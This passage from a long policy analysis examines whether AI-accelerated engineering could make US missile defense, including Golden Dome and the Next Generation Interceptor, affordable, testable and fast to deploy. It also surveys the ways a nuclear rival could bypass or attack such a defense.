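| Starlink's price | $500 | 44 | 285 |
| 10 times cheaper | $500 | 12 | 77 |
| 10 times cheaper | $20 | 4 | 25 |
| 100 times cheaper | $20 | 0.7 | 4 |

Only the last row brings the ratio below 1, and only for liquid-fueled missiles. That result requires satellites that contain a cooled infrared sensor, a rocket and a homing vehicle, yet cost about $21,000 a tonne, less than many new cars of the same weight. Replacing the satellites for 20 years would raise that ratio to nearly 3. If each solid-fueled missile cost the attacker $210 million, the ratios in the last two rows would be about 2.4 and 0.4, so a rival with American costs would be much easier to outspend.

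The United States could afford a defense against a poor country even at a ratio above 1. With hardware ten times cheaper and launch at $500 per kilogram, it would pay about $1.5 billion to counter each solid-fueled missile. Enough interceptors for the 50 ICBMs that North Korea may have by 2035 would cost about $77 billion, and they would have to be replaced every five years. At the same price, countering 700 Chinese missiles would cost more than $1 trillion every five years. China's launch sites are farther apart than North Korea's, which would lower the cost somewhat, but China could also afford to keep adding missiles.

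AI may have its best chance of reversing the cost ratio with ground-based interceptors. Space-based interceptors spend most of their lives out of range of any given launch site, while a ground-based interceptor stays in position and, according to CBO, can last 20 years or more. Harrison told Defense One that ground-based interceptors "scale with threats" and space-based ones do not. If Pimpale is right that AI could cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million, firing four at a warhead would cost $12 million, less than the $20 million missile that carried it.

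That price is optimistic, judging by the accounts of Rocket Lab and Firefly. AI would have to eliminate about 96% of the cost, including roughly nine-tenths of production spending. The defender would also still have to tell warheads from decoys. In the earlier example of a missile with 20 decoys that no sensor could distinguish from the warhead, the defense fired an average of 83 interceptors, which would cost $249 million even at $3 million each. If the attacker used three warheads and no decoys, the interceptors would cost $36 million. The cost ratio could therefore favor the defender against single warheads that it could identify, but would quickly shift in the attacker's favor if the attacker added warheads or good decoys.

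### When both sides have AI

All these cases assume that AI lowers the defender's costs but leaves the attacker's unchanged. If AI makes interceptors *d* times cheaper and missiles *a* times cheaper, the ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's is multiplied by *a*/*d*. If the ratio starts at 50 and only the defender's costs fall tenfold, it drops to 5.

Even if both sides had the same AI, it might not reduce their costs equally. An attacker can keep making a missile it designed years ago, with little engineering left to automate, while an interceptor with new sensors and guidance may need much more. Equal percentage savings would leave the ratio of defense costs to offense costs unchanged, but if AI made interceptors ten times cheaper and missiles three times cheaper, the ratio would fall from 50 to 15. With the same savings on missiles, interceptors would have to become 150 times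 cheaper for the ratio to fall to 1. Shared AI could therefore help the defender somewhat, a possibility that Pimpale's argument for a one-sided lead leaves out.

A defender that relied on a one-sided lead would also have to keep it, because it has to replace its interceptor satellites every five years, while the attacker can leave a missile in a silo for decades. If the attacker caught up within five years, it could start adding missiles at the new low price just as the defender's first interceptors needed replacing.

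## How far AI could shorten testing, production and deployment

A country that leads in AI for only a few years has to design, test, build and launch its missile defense within that time. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon's major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and GAO expects the average to rise. Faster research can shorten that time only where research causes the delay.

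### How much of the delay is research

Some delays in weapons programs come from immature technology and software problems. The Pentagon has a fast track that allows about five years for a new weapon, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports that contractors finished a new missile-warning satellite four months late, in January 2026, and that its sensor cost about $340 million more than planned because of complex software and engineering problems. AI could probably have saved time on the satellite, since it is already good at writing software and is getting better at engineering.

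Other delays have little to do with a lack of knowledge. In August 2019 the Pentagon canceled the midcourse system's Redesigned Kill Vehicle after its cost had more than tripled. Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled* reports that experts inside and outside the program had repeatedly warned about the problems that led to the cancellation, and that the Missile Defense Agency and its contractors did not adequately address them. People had already found these flaws, though an AI might have found them sooner.

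Sometimes a program is slow only because it lacks money. Northrop Grumman is developing an interceptor for hypersonic weapons, which glide and maneuver on the way to their targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Extra $475 Million Puts Hypersonic Interceptor Program Back on Track* reports that the extra funding brought the interceptor's delivery forward by several years.

### The Next Generation Interceptor

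The Missile Defense Agency replaced the canceled kill vehicle with plans for an entirely new rocket, the Next Generation Interceptor. In 2024 the agency wanted to field it by 2028, and the competing companies thought they could deliver the first interceptors a year earlier, according to Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024). Defense Daily's *GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk* (2024) reported that GAO called the schedule optimistic and objected to starting production before the design was complete.

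The Missile Defense Agency chose Lockheed Martin as the sole contractor for the Next Generation Interceptor in April 2024. A year later its director, Heath Collins, told lawmakers that the interceptor would be at least 18 months late. Trimble attributes the delay to a new solid-fuel rocket motor and supply disruptions in *MDA Admits To 18-Month Delay For MIRV-Killing Interceptor Program*. Collins said the motor would have been the biggest risk whichever company had won, and the agency brought in an additional supplier, according to Defense News' *Could Golden Dome funding get Next Gen Interceptor back up to speed* (2025).

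AI can only partly speed up the development and production of solid-fuel rocket motors. Once lit, a solid motor burns until its fuel is gone. A crack in the fuel exposes more surface to the flame, which raises the pressure and can burst the case. AI could predict how a new fuel shape or recipe would burn and work out why a motor failed. But someone still has to mix the fuel, pour it into the case, let it harden, inspect it and fire it.

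*ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reported in August that the second-stage motor had passed two tests of this kind. In one, engineers loaded a motor case until it burst, and Lockheed Martin says it withstood the required loads before failing. In the other, they held the motor in place in a vacuum chamber that reproduced conditions in low orbit, fired it, and measured its thrust, its pressure and how steadily it burned. The results are good signs that the motor will work, but neither test measured whether the kill vehicle can pick out a warhead and hit it.

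The agency expected to complete the design phase by the end of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year*, and Lockheed Martin aims to field the interceptor by 2030. An older plan, described in Defense Daily's *MDA Reveals More NGI Timeline Details*, scheduled flight tests to start in 2027 and operational tests, in which a weapon is used as troops would use it, in about 2029. If both slip by 18 months, the operational tests will start at about the time the first interceptors enter their silos.

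The dates also allow a rough estimate of how much time AI could save. Going from the cancellation in August 2019 to deployment in mid-2030 would take about 11 years, with a little over seven before the design review at the end of 2026 and three and a half after it. If AI had made everything before the review ten times faster, the total would have been a little over four years, within the three to five that Pimpale allows for building a defense.

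That estimate is generous, because the first seven years also included choosing a contractor and making and firing motors. If that work took half of those years and AI could not shorten it, the path would still take about seven and a half years. It would also produce only a first batch of interceptors, whereas Pimpale's defense needs hundreds on the ground and 100,000 in orbit.

The table gives a judgment on each step from design to operation.

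| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Most calculations, drawings, software and paperwork | Deciding what to build and acting on bad news |
| Component tests | Choosing the most useful tests and explaining failures | Making the parts and firing or breaking them |
| Flight tests | Planning and data analysis | Building interceptors and targets, preparing test ranges |
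| Factories | Work instructions, inspection, robot programming | Installing machines, finding suppliers, obtaining materials |
| Launch | Scheduling and flight planning | Building and flying the rockets |
| Operation | Software updates, fault-finding, training exercises | Earning commanders' trust |

### The midcourse system's flight tests

The existing defense has moved most slowly in flight testing. The American Physical Society counts 20 interception tests of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system in the 25 years from 1999. The system hit its target in 11 of them, and only two of the tests used ICBM-range targets.

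Most of the test conditions favored the defense. In every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When planners included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the mock warhead and programmed the interceptor beforehand to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included complex countermeasures. In a war, the plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each object, but testers have fired more than one at a target only once, when they fired two.

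The Pentagon's testing office has consistently rated these tests low in realism, but it still concludes that the system has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Navy's SM-3 interceptor also destroyed an ICBM-range target near Hawaii in November 2020, though under highly favorable conditions and after the ship had moved to a better position. So there is little doubt that a kill vehicle can hit an object moving at ICBM speed once the right object has been identified.

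How often it would do so is much less certain. Even if the 20 midcourse tests had been identical, 11 hits would be consistent with a true success rate from about 32% to 77% (the 95% confidence interval). With four independent shots at each warhead, about one warhead in five would get through at the lower rate, and fewer than one in 300 at the higher rate. The tests were not identical, because the interceptors carry three types of kill vehicle with different records. The agency has made seven major attempts in 15 years to fix the kill vehicle, and each change makes the older results less relevant.

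Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and few spare interceptors are available. The agency says that testing more often would also require more trained staff and larger test facilities. Cheaper interceptors would help with the cost and the shortage of spares, but not with the staff or facilities. The agency also has a motive to keep the tests easy, because it regards successful tests as a way to show other countries that their missiles are losing value, and a public miss would suggest the opposite.

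### Why a defense is harder to check than a proof

Whether an interceptor will destroy a North Korean warhead depends on how the warhead looks and moves, and on what North Korea releases alongside it. North Korea keeps these things secret and may not have decided them yet, so a computer cannot check whether an interceptor will work the way it checks a formal proof, where the file contains everything it needs.

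The Missile Defense Agency already depends heavily on simulation, partly because safety rules forbid test flights along the paths that enemy missiles would take toward the United States. According to the American Physical Society, the agency's models have given optimistic estimates of the system's performance, and the agency wrote its own descriptions of enemy missiles without having the Defense Intelligence Agency validate them. The Pentagon's testing office reported that, as of 2021, the models fell short of realistic threats in countermeasures, debris, jamming and the number of missiles in an attack. GAO found in 2024 that the simulations used to test the Next Generation Interceptor didn't fully represent how the interceptor would be used.

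AI could fix many of the weaknesses in these simulations. Simulating a larger attack or a messier cloud of debris mainly takes programming and computing power. Data from American flight tests could show where the models are too optimistic about American equipment, but modelers would still have to guess at the enemy's decoys.

If an AI tries a million interceptor designs in a simulator and keeps the one with the best score, it may select a design that does well because of an error in the simulator. This risk grows with the number of designs it tries. Designers would need flight tests to discover the error, so a faster search makes good tests more valuable.

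### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a defense destroys its target with probability *R*, and each test is independent and realistic. The chance of *n* successes in a row is *R*<sup>*n*</sup>. If *R* is 0.95, that chance is 5.1% for 58 tests and 4.8% for 59. Because the chance falls below 5% at 59 tests, passing that many without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the defense is more than 95% reliable. If one test failed, reaching the same confidence would take 93 tests in total.

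The table gives the number of tests needed to show other levels of reliability, assuming no failures and 95% confidence. The midcourse system has averaged 0.8 tests a year. The Navy test-fires its Trident II submarine missile about five times a year, though that missile does not have to hit a moving target.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Tests needed | Years at the midcourse system's pace | Years at Trident's pace | Cost at today's price per test |
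|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 8 | 1 | $1–2 billion |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 3 | $3–4 billion |
| 90% | 29 | 36 | 6 | $6–9 billion |
| 95% | 59 | 74 | 12 | $12–18 billion |
| 97.8% | 135 | 169 | 27 | $27–41 billion |

Six successful tests of a single interceptor, as in the first row, would not be enough. Four shots with a 60% chance each would stop 97% of warheads only if the shots were independent, and those six tests would not show that they are. Showing that the defense meets Wilkening's 97.8% standard for avoiding shared failures would take the 135 tests in the last row, and each would have to involve the whole system, from the first radar contact to the last interceptor.

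Realistic test conditions matter just as much. Fifty-nine hits on a sunlit target with one kind of decoy would demonstrate reliability under those conditions but prove little about reliability against a warhead inside a balloon.

These numbers rest on the assumption that testers know nothing before the first flight, which is too strict. Statisticians can also count what engineers learn from component tests and simulations as evidence. If that evidence deserved the same weight as 40 successful flights, 19 more successes would be enough to demonstrate 95% reliability. That weight would be open to dispute, and the agency's present simulations do not deserve it. The testing office judged them insufficient even to support a numerical estimate of the system's effectiveness.

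### Building and launching thousands

A defense that passes its tests still has to be manufactured. Lockheed Martin opened a factory for the Next Generation Interceptor in Courtland, Alabama, on June 1, 2026, according to Lockheed Martin's *Next Generation Interceptor (NGI)*. The interceptor had not yet had its final design review. Starting early saves time, but if flight tests reveal a flaw, the Missile Defense Agency may have to take finished interceptors apart, as it did with the midcourse system.

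AI could remove some ordinary factory problems. The defense news site DefenseScoop reported GAO's finding that "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards" had delayed the Army's second battery of hypersonic missiles by at least six months. AI could already write clear instructions for assembly workers and check them against the drawings. It would have more trouble fixing a shortage of rocket fuel or a supplier's lack of spare machines.

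Space-based interceptors would have to be built much faster than ground-based ones. To put up the 7,800 satellites in CBO's plan within three years, factories would have to finish 50 a week, more than the 44 ground-based interceptors the United States has deployed in total. After that, they would have to build about 30 a week as replacements, because each satellite lasts only about five years.

Launching the interceptors would be easier. If each weighed 0.6 tonnes, the American Physical Society's figure, one Falcon 9 could carry about 29, so 7,800 would take roughly 270 flights. Over three years, that is one flight every four days, and SpaceX already launches more often than that. Launch capacity is no longer the main reason such a system would take long to deploy, though it would be if Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors each weighed as much.

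### Where Golden Dome stands

Golden Dome has moved quickly by Pentagon standards, mostly in the parts that depend on software. In April 2026 the Space Force announced 20 agreements with 12 companies to develop space-based interceptors, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. By August the companies had passed a first round of ground tests, according to *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026).

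The Arms Control Association reported that the ground tests involved sending sensor data to interceptors and running spacecraft engines, and that not every company had to run the same tests. Guetlein described this stage as settling the design and testing components, and no interceptor flew. The next of the four planned stages begins in 2027, when each company has to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each company that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will receive another $40 million. Reaching a fixed point is much easier than hitting a missile that is accelerating and might swerve, so even if every company succeeded, the hardest part of boost-phase defense would remain untested.

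Golden Dome's first two large trials mainly tested software. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes Brian Gibson, the deputy in charge, as saying they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. One took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The range is about 160 km long, which is enough to fly drones, cruise missiles and short-range rockets as targets but too short for an ICBM's full flight.

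A trial against drones and cruise missiles can show that a command network passes a target from one sensor to another and assigns the right weapon to it, which a defense against ICBMs also requires. But drones and cruise missiles fly through the air at a small fraction of a warhead's speed and don't release decoy balloons, so shooting them down is not evidence that the network could find a warhead in space. Another Golden Dome official, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details that would let others judge its performance.

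The planned constellation of low-orbit satellites to track the missiles is also behind schedule and over its first cost estimates, according to GAO's *Can DOD's ambitious new missile threat tracking system deliver*.

The Pentagon now plans an initial capability by the summer of 2028 and a finished system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). MeriTalk notes that the 2035 date is seven years later than originally planned. Guetlein has said that the 2028 version will concentrate on connecting existing weapons. The Space Force also hopes to demonstrate a first space-based capability by then. Since the Next Generation Interceptor is not due until 2030, the 2028 version would have to rely mainly on the present 44 interceptors to protect the country from ICBMs, perhaps with help from the Navy's SM-3s. Better software could help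 the old interceptors reach the right place, but they would have the same infrared sensors and the same difficulty with decoys.

Lasers and other new technologies are planned for the 2035 version, which AI-accelerated research has the most time to help. These dates depend on funding from Congress. In November, Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion for Golden Dome on top of about $400 million in the regular budget, a little over half of what the Pentagon had requested.

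### The case for a much faster path

The strongest counterargument is that the Pentagon's record shows how long missile defense takes when every interceptor is expensive and nearly handmade. Flight tests are rare because they are expensive, which in turn helps keep their price high. AI could break this cycle by making interceptors and targets cheaper. If that brought the price of a test down to $20 million, 59 tests would cost about as much as six do today. At one test a week, they would take less than 14 months.

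Golden Dome's competition is a small step in this direction. If all 12 companies fly once in 2027, they will make as many flights that year as the midcourse system makes in 15 years, although the flights will test different designs and none has to hit a target. Gibson says the program wants to "learn where failure is", which is a better approach than treating each test as a public demonstration.

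Simulation could also do more. GAO found that few weapon programs test a complete digital prototype or keep a full digital twin, a computer model that receives continuous data from the real weapon. The Pentagon could therefore make much more use of existing simulation methods, and AI would reduce the labor needed to build the models. The finding can also be read more pessimistically, because GAO has recommended these methods for years and the Pentagon has been slow to adopt them.

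Several kinds of evidence would make the fast path much more believable. One would be a simulation that predicts misses as well as hits, with engineers publishing its forecast before each flight, or giving it to an outside panel if the details are secret. Another would be a company that misses, finds the cause, changes the design and flies again within weeks. A third would be interceptors taken at random from an automated factory that perform as well as the prototypes. A fourth would be success in a test where an independent team, of the kind JASON recommended, chooses the decoys and the launch time without telling the defenders. That success would count for more than any number of scripted hits, and no test on the public record comes close to it yet.

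Even then, the defender would have to keep testing. Suppose a rival changes its decoys every two years, and each change makes the earlier tests irrelevant. A defender that flew one test a week and never missed would need almost 14 months to show 95% reliability against the new decoys, which would leave about ten months before the next change. It would have even less time if it learned of the change late.

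## How an attacker could bypass or attack the defense

Even if the defense could stop any ICBM fired at the United States, a rival could still deliver nuclear weapons in another way, or disable the defense first. Some alternatives begin with a large rocket, so interceptors in orbit might stop them too. Others travel only by air, sea or land, and the country would need an entirely separate defense against each.

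### Other weapons that start on a rocket

A hypersonic glider rises on a ballistic missile, separates from it and skims through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. Russia put an intercontinental glider called Avangard into service in December 2019. Gliders fly too low for the ground-based midcourse interceptors and the SM-3, which can hit targets only in space, and their turns keep the defender from calculating where they will land. Stopping a glider after its booster has burned out would require satellites that can track it throughout its flight and a new interceptor, such as the one Northrop Grumman is developing. Air resistance helps the defender a little by slowing the glider and making it hot enough for infrared sensors to detect.

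A missile can also put a warhead into low orbit and brake it before it completes a lap, a method called fractional orbital bombardment. The warhead can then arrive from the south, behind radars that face north. The Soviet Union kept such missiles in service from 1969 to 1983, and in 2021 China tested a glider that circled the globe before coming down. The Defense Intelligence Agency counted no such weapons in service in 2025 but projected that China would have 60 and Russia 12 by 2035. The defender would need radars and interceptors that cover the southern approaches, or enough satellites to cover every direction.

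Moric points out that submarines could fire ballistic missiles from near the American coast. A missile fired from 2,000 km away would arrive in roughly 11 minutes, and one fired from the Atlantic would pass nowhere near the interceptors in Alaska and California. Defending against such missiles would require radars facing the sea and shorter-range interceptors along both coasts. But a submarine that comes so close risks being sunk, and it can usually fire from safer waters. On October 28, 2026, for example, a Russian submarine submerged in the Sea of Okhotsk, off Russia's Pacific coast, hit a target in the northwest of the country with a Bulava missile (Nilsen, *Nuclear-capable Bulava missile hit target at Cape Kanin*, 2026).

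### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile is a pilotless aircraft that flies so low that the curve of the Earth blocks it from the view of distant ground radars. A ground radar can detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km from more than 3,000 km away. The same radar on a 30-meter tower can't detect a cruise missile flying at 100 meters until it is about 64 km away. At 900 km/h, the missile covers that distance in a little over four minutes.

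A national defense against cruise missiles would need airborne radars or many ground-based ones, with fighters or short-range interceptors near everything worth protecting. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the cheaper ways of defending the 48 contiguous states would cost roughly $75 billion to $180 billion over 20 years. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that China had about 1,000 land-attack cruise missiles and Russia had 300 to 600, and projected that each would have 5,000 by 2035. Most of these missiles have to be launched from a bomber, ship or submarine that the United States could attack first.

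Faster missiles would leave the defense less time to respond. The Russian Navy has commissioned the *Perm*, the first submarine to carry Zircon hypersonic cruise missiles as standard, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Receives Nuclear Submarine Perm, First Standard Carrier of Zircon Missiles* (2026). Russia says Zircon can fly about 1,000 km at nine times the speed of sound. At that speed, it would cover 500 km in about three minutes.

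Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile is powered by a small nuclear reactor, so it could take a long detour around any defense. In October 2025 Russia's military chief reported a flight of 14,000 km in about 15 hours, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). That is about 930 km/h, the speed of an airliner, so a fighter could shoot it down if the pilot knew where to look. Russia had tested the missile at least 13 times by 2019, with only two partial successes. President Vladimir Putin declared testing complete, but in August 2026 ships and aircraft gathered in the Arctic as if for another round.

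### Poseidon and smuggled bombs

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo about 24 meters long, would cross an ocean and explode off a coastal city. Its first purpose-built carrier, the submarine *Khabarovsk*, went to sea for trials on August 17, 2026, according to Nilsen's *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026). The submarine reportedly carries six Poseidons, each with a claimed range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 meters. Putin said in October 2025 that one had run on its reactor for a time after launch. Experts expect the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030, according to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*.

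The same article gives a top speed of 60 to 70 knots, at which 10,000 km would take more than three days. The delay hardly matters for retaliation, which can deter even if it arrives late. But it gives the defender time to hunt for the torpedo, which is loud at that speed. At 10 knots it would be much quieter but would need about three weeks. The defender would need seabed listening networks, patrol aircraft and torpedoes that can dive deep enough. Following the submarines that carry Poseidon might work better, because Russia plans only three and has not confirmed starting the third. Eighteen Poseidons would be a small arsenal, but a country unwilling to lose even one coastal city would have to stop them all.

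An attacker could also smuggle a bomb into the country and leave it there, as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes. There is no public evidence that any country has done this. The United States already scans nearly all incoming shipping containers for radiation, but shielding can hide uranium, and a small boat may never pass a detector. But the attacking government would have to trust a small team with a nuclear weapon for months, and discovery might start the war the government hoped to prevent. The bomb also couldn't deter anyone unless the government revealed it, which would set off a search.

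| Way in | Approximate time to target | Could interceptors in orbit help? |
|---|---|---|
| Glider on an ICBM | 30 to 40 minutes | Yes, while its booster burns |
| Warhead placed briefly in orbit | An hour on a southern route | Yes, while its booster burns |
| Submarine missile fired from 2,000 km | 11 minutes | Yes, though its engines may stop sooner |
| Ordinary cruise missile fired from 1,000 km | 67 minutes | No |
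| Burevestnik over 14,000 km | 15 hours | No |
| Poseidon over 10,000 km | More than three days | No |
| Smuggled bomb | Already in place | No |

### Blinding radars and opening gaps

The few large radars that guide today's interceptors stand at known sites, so an attacker could hit them with cruise missiles or with drones launched nearby. In May 2024, drones from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, reportedly damaged a Russian early-warning radar. Tracking satellites would reduce the dependence on a few radars, but anyone with a good telescope or radar can predict their orbits.

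Moric describes how an attacker could use cheap missiles or maneuvering satellites to open a gap in a constellation of interceptors and then fire ICBMs through it. The gap can be small. If each interceptor can fly 400 km before a solid-fueled missile burns out, only about ten of the 7,800 in CBO's plan are within range of a launch site at a given moment. The attacker can work out which ten will be overhead and fire at them about five minutes before launching its ICBMs. Each satellite could use its interceptor to defend itself, but then couldn't use it against an ICBM.

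The attacker would find it hard to hit with all ten of ten shots, so it would want spares. It would also give up surprise, which would matter in an unprovoked attack but much less in retaliation, when the war has already begun.

The defender could add guard satellites, but Moric argues that they and the extra layers of interceptors would multiply the cost. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink acknowledged in September 2026 that the United States has weapons in orbit to defend its forces, according to ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026), but he gave no sign that they could protect thousands of satellites. Replacing lost satellites would help in a long war, but a gap of only about three minutes would be enough for the ICBMs to get through.

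A nuclear explosion in orbit could do wider damage. It would disrupt radar and leave radiation that destroys satellites over the following weeks. An American test in 1962 disabled several satellites this way. China and Russia would lose satellites too, so this option suits a country that has few satellites of its own or expects to lose everything anyway.

### What China tested in October 2026

China may have begun testing interceptors in orbit. A December 5 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), cites three anonymous people familiar with the test. They said that in late October a satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile toward a missile launched from Earth. This would be the first publicly known attempt to intercept a missile from orbit. Reuters could not determine whether the projectile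 hit the missile, or where the missile came from or ended up.

The independent evidence is circumstantial. *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Shiyan-33's path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan in northern China on October 31, but that nobody has confirmed a link. The tracking company LeoLabs saw "minor indications" of unusual behavior on September 2 and October 27, but said these were not enough to establish a clear connection, according to *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026). Close-up images from another company, Vantor, show steerable thrusters but no obvious launcher, although a weapon made for use in a vacuum need not look like an ordinary missile.

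ABC News's two sources said the test left no dangerous debris field. That is consistent with a miss, but a hit is also possible, because most fragments of a missile on a ballistic path would soon have fallen back to Earth. A Pentagon official confirmed that the department knew of a Chinese "space weapon test" but did not describe the target. China's Foreign Ministry said it opposed weapons in space but gave no direct answer about China's own, according to the Ukrainian news report *МЗС Китаю зробило заяву щодо гонки озброєнь на орбіті* from РБК-Україна.

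Two of Reuters's sources said American officials also see the weapon as a threat to satellites. A satellite coasts along a predictable orbit, so it is an easier target than a rising missile. But China could already threaten a constellation in low orbit before this test, because it destroyed a satellite with a ground-launched missile in 2007. A Chinese missile defense would face the same geometric constraints as Golden Dome.

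### Whether rivals are already responding

China and Russia called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing in a joint statement in May 2025. That September, Putin offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian nuclear forces, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He said that American plans for interceptors in space, in particular, could end the offer.

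It is harder to show that either country has changed its forces because of Golden Dome, since most of the weapons that could defeat it are older than the program.

| Development | Already under way by | Likely connection to missile defense |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon and its carrier | 2014 | Strong, but to earlier American defenses |
| Burevestnik | 2018 | Strong, but to earlier American defenses |
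| Sarmat ICBM | 2018 | Partial, since it also replaces aging Soviet missiles |
| China's new silo fields | 2021 | Partial, since more silos also help missiles survive a first strike |
| Shiyan-33 | March 2026, when China launched it | Unknown |

In March 2018 Putin presented Poseidon, Burevestnik, Sarmat and Avangard as answers to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Leaders have other reasons to build impressive weapons, but Poseidon and Burevestnik would make little sense if ICBMs were sure to get through. Russia therefore probably began adapting to missile defense more than a decade ago. It has started to deploy Sarmat, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026).

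Moric's figures imply that a major attack could involve about 600 Chinese or 1,500 Russian warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, but it was already forecasting this before Golden Dome existed, so a Chinese response to the program would show up as growth beyond that forecast. The Pentagon's December 2025 report left the forecast unchanged, but its warhead count ran only through 2024, before Trump ordered the program in January 2025. It is also unclear whether Shiyan-33 was a response, because China launched it 14 months after the order and satellites often take longer than that to develop.

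### Finishing before the rival adapts

A defender wins the race if it can finish its defense before a rival that has noticed the program can put an adequate response in place. If the defense takes four years to build and stays secret for the first, the rival has three years to respond. A new kind of weapon would probably come too late, judging by the submarine *Khabarovsk*, which Russia began building in 2014, planned to have in service by 2020 and was still testing in 2026. But the rival would win if it could load enough stored warheads onto its existing missiles within two years.

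A rival can lag in most areas and still keep up with the defense if it has one quick response that works. Even in Moric's ideal case for the defender, adding missiles costs one-eighth as much as stopping them. But a defense with enough spare capacity could make the quick response inadequate and push a lagging rival toward slower responses.

AI would speed up both sides' work, so a rival with comparable AI would be much harder to beat. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that Russia will not have comparable AI, but a rival in that position might still get computing power and advanced models from a country such as China. China might well supply them to Russia, because a defender that had neutralized Russia's missiles could then use its full defensive capacity against China's.

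The Chinese test also gives some reason to doubt that a rival would see a missile defense coming. Companies could photograph Shiyan-33 from about 50 km away, yet Chinese state media called it a scientific satellite, and sky watchers missed the October test until Reuters reported it. A country might similarly hide interceptors among thousands of communications satellites. The secret would be hard to keep, since American officials did identify Shiyan-33 as a weapon, and a network meant to stop hundreds of missiles would need many more tests. But even a year of doubt about the satellites' purpose could decide the outcome of a three-year race.

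A rival losing the race could attack the defense while it is still weak. With 5% of the satellites in CBO's analysis in orbit, a launch site would, on average, have one interceptor within range only about half the time. The rival could hack suppliers or disable early satellites in ways that looked like accidents. Open attacks would be riskier, because the country building the defense would still have nuclear weapons.

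### Threatening to explode weapons at home

A country that could not deliver any of its nuclear weapons might threaten to explode them where they are. In Goldstein and Salib's version of this threat, the explosions would harm other countries by causing a nuclear winter, but the physics is doubtful. In studies of nuclear winter, most of the cooling comes from the soot of burning cities, and exploding a stockpile in a desert or on the tundra would produce far less soot.

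A salted bomb would do its harm through fallout rather than soot. Its builder would surround it with a material such as cobalt, which the explosion would turn into a long-lived source of radiation. Winds would carry some of the fallout abroad, but the heaviest would usually land on the country that set off the bomb and on its neighbors. The threat would be believable mainly from leaders who expected their country to be destroyed anyway, especially if they had handed the decision to an automatic system. The defender would then have to find and disable the bomb before the system could react. A false alarm could also set it off in peacetime.
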